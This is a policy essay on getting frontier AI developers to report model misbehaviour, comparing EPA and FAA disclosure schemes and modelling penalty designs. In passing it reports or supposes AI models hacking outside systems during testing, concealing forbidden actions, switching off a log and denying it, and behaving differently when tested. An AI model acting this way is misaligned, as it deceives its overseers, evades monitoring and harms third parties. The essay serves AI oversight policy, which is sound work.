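Research on the EPA's policy suggests that firms disclose violations partly because they might be inspected. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, the pilot Gabriel Accascina calls for an AI reporting system that draws on NASA's. A reader, Justin Philip Flores, objected in the comments that air traffic controllers and radar operators can see for themselves when an aircraft goes off course, whereas a body that relies on AI developers to volunteer evidence has no comparable leverage. Accascina called this a "very good point" and replied only that a common record would be better than none.

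Outsiders do catch some incidents. Hugging Face caught OpenAI's agents, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the UK's AI Security Institute reported an incident with Claude Mythos 5 from the institute's own testing. Flores mentions an Alibaba agent that a cloud firewall stopped. Rivals also put unintended pressure on each other. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* recounts that Anthropic searched its records in response to OpenAI's incident. But in nearly all of these cases, the model interacted with someone else's computer or ran in someone else's test. Outsiders have no similar way to detect a model that lies to its own developer in a private evaluation.

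The government could supply the missing pressure through inspections. The EPA has hundreds of thousands of hazardous waste sites to watch, but there are so few frontier AI developers that a regulator could visit each one every month.

Testing the developer's own search would make more sense than checking transcripts at random. If ten of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic scanned recorded a break-in, an inspector who read a random million would have about a 2% chance of seeing any of them. Inspectors could instead plant known examples of misbehaviour among the transcripts and count how many the company's monitors flagged. They could also interview staff and check that nobody had deleted logs. This would be new and difficult work for a government agency, but it's the part of the scheme I would least like to leave out, because without it a developer could hide a finding at very little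 risk.

### A corrected valve stays corrected

An inspector can check a new valve by measuring what comes out of the pipe, but if a developer trains its model to stop lying in a particular test, the model may have become more honest or may have learned to recognise the test.

A model's behaviour can depend heavily on the instructions and software it is given. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of how readily a model attacks infrastructure. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. A developer could therefore pass an inspection by changing the instructions while the model's underlying tendency stayed the same.

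Fixes are harder to verify when the misbehaviour is rare. Anthropic found that early versions of Mythos Preview concealed forbidden actions in fewer than one in 100,000 interactions. If a model still misbehaved once in 100,000 runs after a supposed fix, a retest of 10,000 runs would have about a 10% chance of catching it. The regulator would need roughly 300,000 runs to be 95% sure of seeing it at least once, and the test would have to be realistic enough that the model didn't behave differently because it was being tested.

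However, the comparison overstates how well the older schemes verify fixes. The EPA mostly relies on a firm's written statement that it has corrected a violation. Many of the FAA disclosures that auditors sampled didn't show whether the fix was working.

For AI, the regulator could set separate deadlines for containing a model and for showing that it has been fixed. The developer would have to contain the model within days by cutting its internet access, restricting who can use it or withdrawing it, all of which an inspector can verify. Evidence that the model itself has changed could come later, from tests the developer hasn't seen, repeated after several months. Until then, the regulator should record the problem as contained rather than fixed.

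### Lawsuits and headlines may cost more than the fine

Waiving the $1 million maximum penalty under California's reporting law would barely change a developer's decision if a single lawsuit could cost more.

Companies that disclose also face demands to disclose more. Fortune (2026) described heavy pressure on OpenAI from researchers and executives to publish more after its first statement. In his second letter to Anthropic, Greg Casar asked whether the three incidents were the only ones, whether anyone had warned the company beforehand, and how close a model had come to succeeding when it tried to obtain funds. These questions were reasonable, but a company that had kept quiet would not have had to answer them.

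Congress or a state could reduce some of these consequences by keeping the report itself out of court while letting victims prove their case with other evidence. A state couldn't guarantee this in federal court, as the Woodville Pellets case showed, and no legislature can do much about how a foreign prime minister responds. A general duty to report would also help. When only two companies disclose, they look like the two with problems. If every company had to disclose, the public would infer less about a company's character from its report.

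Some developers already disclose embarrassing things. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed that lapse itself. It also raised its estimate of the risk its models had posed in February from very low to low. So the collateral consequences of disclosure don't always deter developers. But Anthropic sells itself partly on safety and may gain more from candour than its competitors would, and we don't know what any developer has chosen not to publish.

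I think this is the hardest of the five problems to solve. The government can stop fining a company, but it can't make the public indifferent to what the company reports, and shouldn't try. Its remaining option is to make not reporting worse for the company.

### Should a safety policy attach consequences to findings?

Most frontier developers publish a policy for managing dangerous models. Such a policy could state in advance what must happen if an audit finds, for example, that a model deceives its overseers. The commitment would be binding only if a law or regulator enforced it, because a company can rewrite its own policy.

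One design is an automatic, fixed fine for any finding of a listed kind, no matter who discovers it. This would prevent anyone from explaining away an awkward result shortly before a launch. But everyone running the tests would know that a positive result would bring a fine. Researchers who disagreed about a transcript would be under pressure to attribute the model's behavior to confusion rather than misalignment, and the company would have reason to choose tests less likely to find problems.

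At the other extreme, findings have no consequences. Researchers can look as hard as they like, and a company that wants a good product will fix much of what they find. But outsiders may never hear about the findings, and a manager can release the model despite them.

A middle course has four parts:

- The law sets a minimum set of tests that every frontier developer must run.
- The developer must report what it finds.
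- It pays a reduced penalty for any related violation if it reports promptly.
- It pays the full penalty if it conceals the finding.

The first part follows from Arnold and Llerena's point about minimum standards for risk assessments.

### One finding under the three designs

Suppose staff at a developer have been using a new model without the monitoring promised in the developer's safety policy, and a law makes this a violation. A test then shows that the model sometimes switches off a log and denies doing so. Reporting the test result would bring $2 million in collateral costs.

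Under automatic penalties, the developer owes $10 million whether it reports or gets caught. With no consequences, it owes nothing. Under the middle course, it owes $1 million if it reports promptly and $20 million if it hides the finding and gets caught. The chance of getting caught is 10% if the regulator relies on leaks and 25% if it also inspects test records. As before, the developer reports only if D + C ≤ pF.

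| Design | Cost of reporting (D + C) | Cost of silence at 10% (pF) | Cost of silence at 25% (pF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic penalty | $12 million | $1 million | $2.5 million |
| No consequences | $2 million | $0 | $0 |
| Middle course | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |

The developer reports only under the middle course with inspections. The break-even chance of detection is 15%. Adding $2 million for lawsuits and bad press to the cost of getting caught doesn't change any of these choices.

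The automatic penalty fails badly because reporting does not reduce it. Even if the regulator were certain to find the problem, silence would cost the developer $10 million and reporting $12 million. Imposing no consequences fails only because of the collateral costs. If the developer could report to a body like NASA without anyone else finding out, those costs might fall close to zero, and it would have no financial reason to stay silent. A confidential channel for minor findings and near misses would therefore be a sensible addition to the middle course.

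The tests have to be compulsory because, on the same figures, a developer would save money by not testing. Say there is a 20% chance that the model has this problem, a proper test costs $200,000, and without a test the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering the missing monitoring. A developer that doesn't test can't be guilty of concealment, so it risks only the ordinary $10 million fine, for an expected cost of $500,000. A developer that tests and reports under the middle course pays $200,000 for the test and, on average, $600,000 for reporting a bad result. If the test finds nothing, the developer still faces the 5% risk of the ordinary fine, which adds $400,000 on average and brings the total expected cost to $1.2 million.

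Now suppose the law fines a developer $5 million for skipping the test. An inspector can easily see whether a test took place, so assume a 50% chance of detection. Skipping the test then costs an extra $2.5 million on average, so the developer runs it.

The EPA gives firms no penalty discount for violations they find through required monitoring. Applying that rule to compulsory AI testing would remove the reward for disclosing results from the tests that matter most. A regulator could instead borrow the EPA's two levels of discount. A developer that promptly reported a result from a required test would get a large reduction, and one that reported a problem found through extra tests of its own would pay no penalty, which would give developers a reason to test beyond the minimum.

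The middle course has weaknesses. Developers may train their models to do well on the required tests, so the tests would have to change often and stay partly secret. A $20 million penalty for concealment could also fall on a team that honestly misread an ambiguous transcript. The EPA's approach would help with this, because a firm can report that it "may have" broken the law and let the regulator decide. Developers might respond by reporting everything, including hundreds of harmless quirks. I would accept this over-reporting, provided the regulator had enough staff to sort through the reports and never treated their number as a measure of success.

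### Waiving the fine without waiving the delay

A promise not to punish those who report a violation should waive only the penalty, not the duty to fix the problem. The EPA still expects a firm to correct the violation, and the FAA expects an airline to ground an aircraft that is overdue for inspection. In Southwest's case, an FAA supervisor waived the grounding as well as the fine. A developer that reports a deceptive model should still have to contain it and, if necessary, hold back its release.

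A delay can cost the developer far more than a fine, and the developer will count it as a cost of reporting. Suppose the regulator in the example holds the model back for three weeks and each week costs $20 million in lost sales. Reporting now costs $63 million instead of $3 million, while hiding the finding still costs $5 million on average, so the developer goes back to saying nothing. With a 25% chance of detection, the penalty for concealment would have to exceed $252 million to make reporting cheaper.

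Part of that sum could come from an economic-benefit penalty. A developer that hid a finding and released on time would forfeit what it had earned by not waiting, $60 million in this case, just as the EPA takes back what a factory saved by not buying a filter.

Making detection more likely and the delay shorter would also help. If an outside tester saw the results of the compulsory tests as they came in, the chance of detection might rise to 90%. If the regulator also had to finish its review in five days, the delay would cost about $14.3 million, bringing the total cost of reporting to about $17.3 million. Silence would cost 90% of $20 million, or $18 million, so the original penalty would be just enough to make reporting cheaper.

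If five days isn't long enough to establish that a model is safe, the regulator could allow a limited release with the risky functions switched off, or extend the delay, provided it gave its reasons in writing. The decision shouldn't rest with one official who deals with the developer every day.
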